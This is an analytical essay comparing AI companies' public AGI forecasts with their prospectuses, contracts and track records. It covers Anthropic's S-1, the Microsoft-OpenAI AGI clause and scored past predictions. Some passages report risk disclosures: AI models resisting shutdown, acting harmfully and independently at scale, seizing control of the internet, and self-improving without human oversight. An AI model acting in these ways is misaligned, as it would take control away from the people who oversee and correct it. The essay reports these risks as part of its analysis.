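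Anthropic made a deal of this kind when it listed, selling $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC alongside the public sale. These companies, which all supply computing capacity, chips or parts for AI, provided about a quarter of the $107 billion that Anthropic raised. They know the industry well, so their investment isn't meaningless. But Anthropic is also their customer, so a fall in demand for AI would reduce both their sales and the value of their shares. This makes them poor independent judges of whether AGI is near.

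The best reply to the charge is Anthropic's revenue growth. Moran reports that the company's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. A loop between suppliers and developers can't produce this growth unless most of the customers are in the loop, and there is no sign that they are. Even OpenAI got only about 9% of its 2025 revenue from its investors Microsoft and SoftBank. The $26 billion is also less than 3% of Anthropic's compute commitments, so paying customers and other investors will have to cover most of the cost.

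This reply supports Anthropic's business more than its AGI forecasts. Fast-growing sales help the company attract investors, so it has less need to exaggerate about AGI. But they are also a reason to buy compute whether or not Anthropic expects AGI, so its purchases are weaker evidence that it does.

Another reply is that people who only wanted money wouldn't ask for a slowdown. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On the day of the listing, he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to "either business or political pressure".

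These statements count against the idea that he is merely selling shares, because a slowdown would delay the products that investors are paying for. But he gives up little by making them. Warnings that AI is dangerously powerful can make it sound like a good investment, and Anthropic raised a record sum two months after the essay. A slowdown that applied to every company would also protect those already in the lead.

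A company gives up much more by stopping work while its competitors continue than by publishing an essay or making a promise, so OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is better evidence of sincerity. But the pause suggests OpenAI was worried about the models it already had, and a company can have good reasons to worry about a model that is well short of AGI.

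## What companies tell investors and business partners

AI companies also describe their future in prospectuses and contracts, where a careless statement can cost them money. Anthropic and SpaceX both sold shares to the public in 2026, and Microsoft and OpenAI have negotiated since 2019 over what should happen if OpenAI reaches AGI.

### How the law treats a prospectus

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a prospectus contains a false statement about a material fact or leaves out a fact that readers need to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone. The directors, the executives who sign the filing and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show they checked the filing with reasonable care.

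A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts consider both the probability and the size of the effect. If a company worth $1.5 trillion sees a 5% chance of losing all its value, the expected loss is $75 billion, so its lawyers would want the risk in the prospectus. A warning about a dramatic event therefore doesn't mean the company thinks it is likely.

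Interviews also carry some legal risk. The general ban on securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers public remarks, but investors have to show that the speaker knew a remark was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In 2018, Musk posted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle the SEC's charges, although a jury later cleared him in a shareholder lawsuit. Lawyers could check whether he had the funding, but they would find it much harder to prove that "AGI has arrived" is false, because there is no agreed test for AGI.

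Since 1995, a legal "safe harbor" has protected many forecasts by companies whose shares already trade, for instance when the company adds meaningful warnings. Congress excluded first share offerings from it. Companies making a first offering still have some protection in court, since specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading and a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out wrong. But without the safe harbor, such a company has good reason to leave out a date for AGI even if its executives believe in one, so a missing date is only weak evidence of doubt.

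Companies have incentives to slant both kinds of statement. Bold claims in interviews attract customers, recruits and investors. A prospectus also has to sell shares, but companies have reason to be cautious in its risk factors, because a company that has warned of a problem is harder to sue when the problem occurs. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. The regulator's staff can also ask a company to support its business claims or say more about its risks, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

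### Powerful AI and dates in Anthropic's S-1

Amodei has publicly given roughly even odds of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Anthropic's S-1, as reported, is much vaguer about timing. According to a passage paraphrased in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, near-future models could automate a substantial part of AI development. A later version uses the word "imminently", but it refers to faster research, not to powerful AI.

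Anthropic was less cautious about how much AI will eventually change. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* paraphrases its draft prospectus as arguing that AI will transform the economy far more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet did. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic effectively put its potential market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. That figure makes sense only if AI can eventually do, or help with, nearly all such work, which is close to Brockman's idea of AGI. But it isn't a sales forecast. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was about 0.17% of $40 trillion, and its revenue could grow severalfold without AGI.

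The prospectus describes a milder effect on jobs than Amodei has. He told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Anthropic told investors to expect disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

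The same thing happened with a warning about autonomous AI. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a September warning by Amodei that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet in six months to a year. Anthropic's S-1 describes a similar danger, that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", but gives no deadline for it.

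### AI that builds AI

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described "closing the loop", a stage in which future versions of Claude would build and train their successors. It dated this stage "20XX?" and called recursive self-improvement "not inevitable".

Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the S-1 that Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop on self-improvement, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. If his paraphrase is accurate, Anthropic made a stronger claim to investors than to the public, because it told investors that the business needs self-improvement.

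A week later, Anthropic added that it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. This is according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), which translates the new passage into Chinese. The two statements are compatible if AI does most of the work and people stay in charge. But people would need time to understand each step, so self-improvement under this plan would be slower than the explosive version.

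Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee giving his own views, distinguishes between using AI as a key input into better AI and handing control of development to AI. Anthropic's investor documents support the first but disclaim the second.

Amodei went further in an essay on November 30, 11 days after the shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, quotes him as calling self-improvement with no human involvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Anthropic now keeps each new frontier model out of research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

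Such a wait matters more as development gets faster. If each model were needed to build the next and took 180 days to build, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 8%. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen it by 47%. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, however short the building time.

### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI-driven research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. Anthropic could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year. The second way also requires that AI be plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and that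 further acceleration be likely.

The company rewrote its account of this threshold twice in 15 days:

| Version of the S-1 | How close Anthropic is to the threshold | Whether it would notice an acceleration in time |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | No statement that it is near | It "may not" |
| November 2 | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, though no current model has | It has failed to in the past |
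| November 10 | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress | It has failed to in the past |

The change in the last column probably has a legal explanation. US courts have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for presenting a problem as only a possibility after it had already happened. Once Anthropic knew it had missed an acceleration, saying so was safer. The new wording is better evidence than an ordinary risk factor because it describes something that happened.

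Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Recursive Self-Improvement Alarm Has Been Triggered*, stresses that AI has not begun to improve itself, though the November 10 wording is easy to misread as announcing that it has. On November 9, Anthropic published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding that the model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and didn't seem close to replacing the research staff. That conclusion is about a single model, so it doesn't conflict with the November 10 document, which forecasts the company's pace.

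Skeptics can call the announcement a sales pitch, since investors might pay more for a company whose research is speeding up. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which is odd for a company seeking publicity. METR had reported five days earlier that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so the wording "may imminently" was becoming hard to defend. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR used the unpublished figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times, while the public version gave only "less than a factor of 2".

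Meeting the threshold also didn't add much to Anthropic's obligations. Under its policy, the company responds with closer monitoring, security research and further risk reports. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The filing is fairly good evidence that Anthropic expects AI to double its pace of research, but not evidence of whether or when research at that pace will produce AGI.

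### Slower growth and slower development

Amodei expects AI revenue to reach trillions of dollars before 2030, but Anthropic warned investors that its growth could slow, and its growth did slow in the third quarter. The Indian Express reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay based on how much they use Claude, many of whom can cut back without breaking a contract. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, so better enforcement could reduce sales.

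Anthropic's draft prospectus is in tension with Amodei's call for slower progress. In September he wrote that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). The draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down alone.

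A company can consistently want a limit on the pace of AI development for everyone and refuse to stop while its rivals continue. Anthropic's founders acknowledged in their letter to investors that safe development may require slowing down, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

Anthropic has since gone further than Mowshowitz's reading suggested. In the October filing, it disclosed that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft. In his November 30 essay, Amodei described a delay of at least six weeks, until January, which may be the same one. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models. That pause, like OpenAI's in September, is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because Anthropic had told investors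 that new models bring in customers and revenue.

### Catastrophic risk

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1, or 28%. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15%. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might "resist shutdown". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this "is not an ordinary technology risk".

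Mowshowitz drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same document. He thinks Anthropic played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems with controlling AI as routine engineering. The warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what some Anthropic researchers say in public.

This is partly because companies use the risk factors in a prospectus to tell investors how they could lose money, so they describe even a disaster as a business problem. Anthropic, for example, wrote that a serious accident involving any company's AI could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business".

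The State of AI argues that Anthropic also risked legal trouble however it described the danger. Describing it as bluntly as its staff do would have given plaintiffs and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) a damaging document to quote. By understating it, Anthropic risked making a filing that its own alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, had publicly contradicted. We can't infer from the restrained language that Anthropic's leaders are less worried than they claim, or from the length of the warnings that they expect a catastrophe.

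### SpaceX and Musk

SpaceX took over Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, so its prospectus covers AI models as well as rockets. In it, the company estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion, according to Mint, or about a quarter of the world's yearly economic output. Like Anthropic's $40 trillion, this is an estimate of the business that AI might compete for, with no date for when AI might win it. Musk does give dates, but he made his November announcement of superintelligence on X, where he didn't have to define the term or name a system.

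The contrast is clearest for orbital data centers, which Musk considers essential to scaling up AI. He wrote in February that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. In April, Reuters reported that SpaceX had warned investors in its draft prospectus that the data centers relied on unproven technology and might not be commercially viable. Musk could have believed his forecast even if his lawyers insisted on the warning, but someone who saw only the forecast would have badly underestimated the risk.

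SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic. If Musk thought SpaceX was about to build superintelligence and needed more compute, he would have a strong reason to keep those chips. SpaceX has the same right to cancel as Anthropic, so he could get the chips back fairly quickly after early 2027. For now, the contract suggests that SpaceX values the rent more than anything it could train on them.

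### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, but the license and commercial terms excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI presented this arrangement as a way to keep AGI under the control of a nonprofit board instead of an investor.

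The clause meant that a lot of money could depend on whether a model counted as AGI. In a lawsuit in February 2024, Musk claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's license. He withdrew the case that June and filed a new one in August. Almost nobody else thought GPT-4 was AGI, but his claim showed that a vague definition could lead to a dispute over who owned the leading AI model.

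A 2023 agreement reportedly added the test based on profit, which protected Microsoft's return on its investment. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that the test required a system capable of generating the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion. *Wired* later reported that the contract's term for this was "sufficient AGI" and that OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to declare it, though the board could still separately declare AGI under the charter.

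Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Patel in February 2025 that companies claiming an AGI milestone for themselves were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real test would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. He had an interest in saying so, since Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration of AGI.

The companies rewrote the terms in October 2025, and again in April 2026:

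| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's agreement needed for the profit test | An independent expert panel must verify OpenAI's declaration | The main payments and license no longer depend on it |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models | Excludes AGI | Runs to 2032 and includes models made after AGI | Runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive |
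| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Exclude revenue from AGI | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030 up to a cap, whatever progress OpenAI makes |
| Cloud services for OpenAI's programming interface | Microsoft has exclusive rights | Microsoft keeps exclusive rights until AGI | OpenAI can use any cloud company |

OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and the October 2025 panel took away its power to end those payments on its own. If OpenAI's revenue had reached $100 billion a year, a verified declaration of AGI would have saved it $20 billion a year, which would have strongly tempted it to declare early. The panel would have faced the same problem as everyone else, because the companies did not publish the definition or tests it was to use.

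The April 2026 terms removed most of OpenAI's incentive to declare AGI for contractual reasons. The companies haven't published the full contract, so the panel may still have some role. But when Brockman said in September 2026 that people could reasonably feel they were in the AGI era, his remark had no obvious effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Not making a formal declaration had no obvious effect either, so it isn't evidence that the company privately thinks AGI is far off.

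The long negotiation shows that both companies took AGI seriously enough to argue over who would own it. In the end they replaced the term with calendar dates and a cap, which accountants can check. This suggests that they found the term too uncertain to base large payments on.

### Where investor documents support the public claims

Of the companies' public claims, the investor documents most strongly support the claim that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic made the same claim to investors, accepted legal liability for it, and strengthened it as the share sale approached. The documents also confirm that Anthropic and SpaceX want to sell AI for a very large share of the world's work. Their statements about timing, and about whether AI should ever run its own development, are much more cautious.

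Anthropic left out much of what an investor would need to judge its forecast that its research would speed up. Zinner notes that the company didn't identify the future models behind its decision about the threshold, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Anthropic also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's public report. Its draft prospectus didn't disclose how much it spends on safety research, although the company said elsewhere that safety received 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July. The forecast carried legal liability, but investors had no timetable against which to check it later.

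## Past predictions of AGI and how they turned out

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In 1985 the best AI products were still expert systems. Simon was among the ablest people in the field, and he later won a Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, and a Nobel Prize in economics.

Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had made narrower predictions in 1957, that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Both came true about 30 years late. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon's more general prediction is now 41 years overdue.

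### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Judging how well people usually predict AI takes more than one famous failure. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 predictions to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts.

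The predicted dates were often 50 years apart. The most common choice, a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction, appeared in 21 of the 62 predictions labeled as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). A common explanation is that a date 20 years away makes the predictor's work seem important but can't be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that experts always predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. It has little support, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

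Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one of the options. As a result, several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

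Armstrong's analysis in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* grouped predictions by the predictor's occupation. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of the predictions by AGI researchers, 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by everyone else. AGI researchers may be more optimistic because they know more, or because optimists choose to work on AGI. The analysis couldn't show which group was more accurate, because human-level AI hadn't arrived.

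By 2012, 15 of the dated predictions had failed. Armstrong and Sotala found that these looked much like the rest, and suggested that recent predictors were probably making the same mistakes. This is weak evidence, because only predictions with early dates could have failed by then. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050, for example, couldn't have been in the failed group.

Published predictions also come from people who wanted to publish one. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in the early 1970s, most thought human-level machines were about 50 years away or more. Armstrong and Sotala's database appears to count that whole survey as one prediction, with the same weight as a single journalist's guess. AI Impacts points out that when predictions disagree widely, many of them must be wrong, but that the overall spread of dates could still be informative.

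### What the old record says about today's companies

Most of the dates that today's company leaders give for AGI are one to five years away, rather than the 20 years that earlier forecasters habitually gave. The leaders will probably still be in charge when those dates arrive, so they risk more damage to their reputations than Simon did. They also stand to make more money than he did in the meantime.

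Every prediction of AGI that has clearly come due has failed, but the same is true of any technology until it first works. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for 50 years, and the brothers flew in 1903. A long run of failures is a good reason to doubt a confident date, but it doesn't prove that the next date is wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" is more useful for judging a claim based on spending. People are fairly good at predicting when a project will finish if it needs only work and money (grind), but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea (insight). Amodei's Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis implies that AGI is mostly grind. If he is right, a company could schedule AGI roughly as it schedules a data center. Armstrong and Sotala would accept such a schedule only from someone who had shown that no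 new insight is necessary, and they found that many predictors had not shown this.

Their example of an insight that nobody could schedule was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They thought the problem's age hinted that it wasn't about to be solved. If the proof announced in November 2026 holds up, AI companies may be able to produce some kinds of insight with compute. That would strengthen Amodei's case, though a proof is easier to check than a new way of learning.

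### What a fair score requires

When an interviewer asked Altman in November 2024 what he was looking forward to in 2025, he answered "AGI" and then mentioned having a child. It's hard to call this a forecast, though many people have since listed it as a failed one.

A prediction also needs an outcome that people can check. Armstrong and Sotala's collection includes a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which nobody can score without first defining the term. Predictions of "AGI" are often hard to score for the same reason.

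Predictions should be judged by someone other than the person who made them. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong later asked volunteers to rate 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and only 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". Kurzweil may still have been honest, since people who know what they meant tend to read their own words generously.

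*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organization RAND, recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. The advice is sound, although models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the report's drafting, under human direction and with human fact-checking.

The sample should also include correct predictions that drew little attention, such as an executive's statement that next year's model would be better at coding, and not just the predictions people remember because they failed.

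Predictions with a probability need a different kind of score. A common one is the Brier score:

score = (probability given − result)²

The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy by squaring the difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81, while someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25. A single score is little evidence of skill, because even a good forecaster's 50% predictions should fail half the time. According to RAND, the field has too few settled forecasts to check whether AGI forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

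### Company leaders' predictions that have come due

The table includes successes as well as failures, but it isn't a random sample. Bold claims are easier to find than dull ones, so the true success rate is probably higher than the table shows.

| Speaker | Wording | Said | Due | Outcome | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | July 2020 | July 2025 | Wrong | Musk, implicitly, by giving later dates |
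| Altman | Programs will "read legal documents and give medical advice" | March 2021 | March 2026 | Right | No formal judge, but millions of people use chatbots for this |
| Amodei | In an hour's conversation, "basically like a generally well educated human" | August 2023 | August 2025 to August 2026 | Roughly right | Academic tests, using shorter conversations |
| Musk | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Wrong | Musk, implicitly, by giving later dates |
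| Amodei | Training a model will cost "$5 or $10 billion" | April 2024 | 2025 to 2026 | Too high for a final run | Outside estimates |
| Altman | Agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | First part right, second mostly wrong | Business surveys and outside researchers |
| Amodei | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | March 2025 | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, disputed for Anthropic | Redwood Research; Amodei disagrees |
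| Amodei | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months | March 2025 | March 2026 | Not met | Anthropic's own data |
| Altman | Systems that can "figure out novel insights" | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Right, at least in mathematics | Proof-checking software |
| Altman and Pachocki | An automated AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | OpenAI |

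In 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by a specific date, which was a fairly clear claim. Gary Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that the prediction would fail, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million, but Musk didn't take it. In January 2026, after the deadline had passed, Musk said that such AI might arrive by the end of that year and would arrive no later than 2027. By September he had moved the date again, and two months later he announced superintelligence. Someone who keeps predicting an event for the next year or two will eventually be right if it ever happens, so one success after repeated misses would deserve little credit.

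**Amodei on 90% of code.** In March 2025, Amodei said of AI writing 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He didn't limit the claim to Anthropic. In October, he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in November 2025, concludes that the prediction hadn't come true, though the situation was "somewhat complicated".

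Whether AI was writing 90% of code by September 2025 depends on what counts as code. AI may already have been writing nearly all single-use scripts, but code that a company merges into its permanent systems is a stricter measure. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, a figure Anthropic gave for May 2026. The 90% claim therefore probably wasn't true of merged code eight months earlier, even at Anthropic, but it was much closer to the truth than most programmers expected in March 2025.

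The claim was also less important than it sounded. AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's merged code in autumn 2025, but the company's staff estimated that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, according to Redwood Research.

**Altman on agents.** Altman had written that agents "may" change the output of companies in 2025. He didn't promise this, but he chose to raise the possibility. OpenAI and its rivals released several agents that year, and programmers in particular used them heavily. It is less clear whether agents changed the output of companies. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025, 23% of respondents said their organization was expanding its use of agents, and no more than 10% said so for any single department. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, said agents would need about a decade of work to become what people had promised.

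**OpenAI's research intern.** Pachocki said OpenAI's dates for automated research might be quite wrong. He called them internal goals, so they were partly plans as well as predictions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its research intern goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

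OpenAI wrote the definition, collected the data and announced the result itself. Its published figures leave room for doubt. In October its agents still failed at most tasks that take a person four to eight hours, and they presumably do worse on tasks that take days. A manager might still find such an intern very useful, since letting it try again costs little. OpenAI's claim of success is plausible, but no outsider has confirmed it.

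Amodei's prediction about the cost of training is the most relevant to training budgets, but it can't be scored properly without knowing whether he meant the final training run or everything a company spends on research compute. If he meant the final run, he was several times too high, since by a rough estimate all of Anthropic's final runs in the first half of 2026 cost no more than $1.3 billion together. If he meant all research compute, he was about right, because Anthropic alone spent about $5.9 billion on research and its own use of Claude in those six months.

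### Anthropic's forecast to the White House

Anthropic's most important forecast is about to come due. On March 6, 2025, the company answered a White House request for ideas on a national AI plan. The document and the blog post about it contain three versions of the forecast:

1. In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".
2. The blog post by Anthropic was firmer. The company wrote that it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027".
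3. The submission also contains the flat statement that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends on January 20, 2029.

The first version can hardly be proven wrong, since something that "could" happen may also not happen. The second will be wrong if powerful AI hasn't arrived by about the middle of 2027, and the third if it hasn't arrived by January 2029. The blog post attributes its version to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Redwood Research notes that Amodei wrote there only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

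Unlike most companies, Anthropic said what it meant by powerful AI. It listed four properties, which current systems have to different degrees.

One prediction was that AI would match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner's intellectual ability in most disciplines. Recent results in mathematics suggest that AI may have reached this level in that field, but there is no comparable evidence for most other disciplines.

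**The ability to use every interface that people use for digital work**, such as a mouse, keyboard, browser, audio and video, was the easiest of the four. In October 2024, five months before the submission, Anthropic had released a tool that let Claude operate a computer. Current systems can largely do this, though not always reliably.

Anthropic predicted AI that could **work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks**. Current systems can do this for hours, but METR's tests don't show whether they can do it for weeks, because the tests can't measure much beyond 16 hours. It is also unclear whether Anthropic meant tasks that would take a person weeks or tasks that an AI would work on for weeks. An AI could get far more done in that time than a person could.

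There are early examples of AI controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, had cut the cost of one way of making proteins by 40%, though this is far short of running factories.

No known system has all four at the required level. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer", which points to mid-2027 to mid-2028. In his September essay, he still wrote that models had yet to reach critical levels of capability, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). On November 30, he wrote that AI couldn't yet build its own successor without people, but might be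 able to in the near future.

Amodei's outer limit has moved much further than his central estimate. In February 2025, he wrote that AI comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". A year later, he told Patel that he was 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years, or by about 2035. The two statements are consistent only if he became less sure. He may well have had good reasons, but he didn't present the second statement as a correction.

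### Greenblatt's test of the forecast

Greenblatt turned Anthropic's description into a test. He argued that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do it now
- do virtually all the remote scientific work at any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

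He would count the forecast as false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He gave it a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic never stated a probability, so he assumed the company meant about 50%.

He also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to see what would have to happen in 2026. He did this by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, to about 60% of its length. He gave his own expectations alongside the compressed timeline, so both can now be compared with events.

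| | Path to powerful AI in March 2027 | Greenblatt's own expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup of research engineers | About 5 times by September 2026 | About 1.75 times by the end of 2026 | Anthropic's staff reported about 12 times, partly in informal polls |
| Engineering tasks that AI usually completes at an AI company | Many months of work by September 2026 | Nearly a day's work by the end of 2026 | About two hours of research work at OpenAI in October 2026 (estimated) |
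| METR's time horizon at 50% success | Far above the trend | About 16 hours by the end of 2026 | At least 16 hours by early 2026 |
| Research engineering | Fully automated by December 2026 | Not automated | No company has shown this |

Progress on METR's tests was much faster than the trend Greenblatt relied on. The reported speedup also exceeded the path he considered very unlikely. He estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. METR's findings about Anthropic imply an effect of about that size, so the employees' estimate may be less inflated than it looks.

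But Anthropic's forecast requires AI that can do long pieces of real work unsupervised, and AI can't do that yet. OpenAI's figures put agents behind even Greenblatt's cautious expectation. The comparison is imperfect, because he had engineering tasks in mind and OpenAI measured many kinds of research tasks at a different company. Still, those differences are far too small to explain the gap between two hours and many months.

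Greenblatt wrote in advance that he would raise his estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15% if engineers were three times as fast by June 2026 and AI usually completed tasks that take several weeks. AI seems to have met the first condition, perhaps somewhat late, but not the second. By his own rules, powerful AI by early 2027 should therefore still look unlikely, though he was too pessimistic about the speed of progress. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* and recently moved its forecast five months earlier, expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

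If the forecast fails, it will discredit Anthropic less than some critics will say. With a probability of 50%, Anthropic would get a Brier score of 0.25 either way. Greenblatt, at 6%, would get a nearly perfect 0.004 if powerful AI doesn't arrive and a terrible 0.88 if it does. A failure is only about 1.9 times as likely on Greenblatt's view as on Anthropic's (94% against 50%), so it would be modest evidence that he understands AI progress better. A success would be about eight times as likely on Anthropic's view as on Greenblatt's (50% against 6%).

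If the forecast fails, Anthropic could also blame its own caution. It will extend the six-week delay to its next model if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January 2027, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A model that begins training in January is unlikely to be ready early in the year. But the forecast covered the whole industry and had no exception for voluntary delays. A six-week delay at one company could explain missing the forecast by a few months, but not by a year or more.

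In the submission, Anthropic also made a forecast that is easier to check. It projected that by 2027, training a single leading model would take linked data centers drawing about 5 GW, and it urged the government to aim for 50 GW of additional power for AI by the same year. A company could link several sites in 2027, but reaching 5 GW would take, by Dylan Patel's estimate, at least 25 times as much power as Anthropic used to pre-train Mythos.

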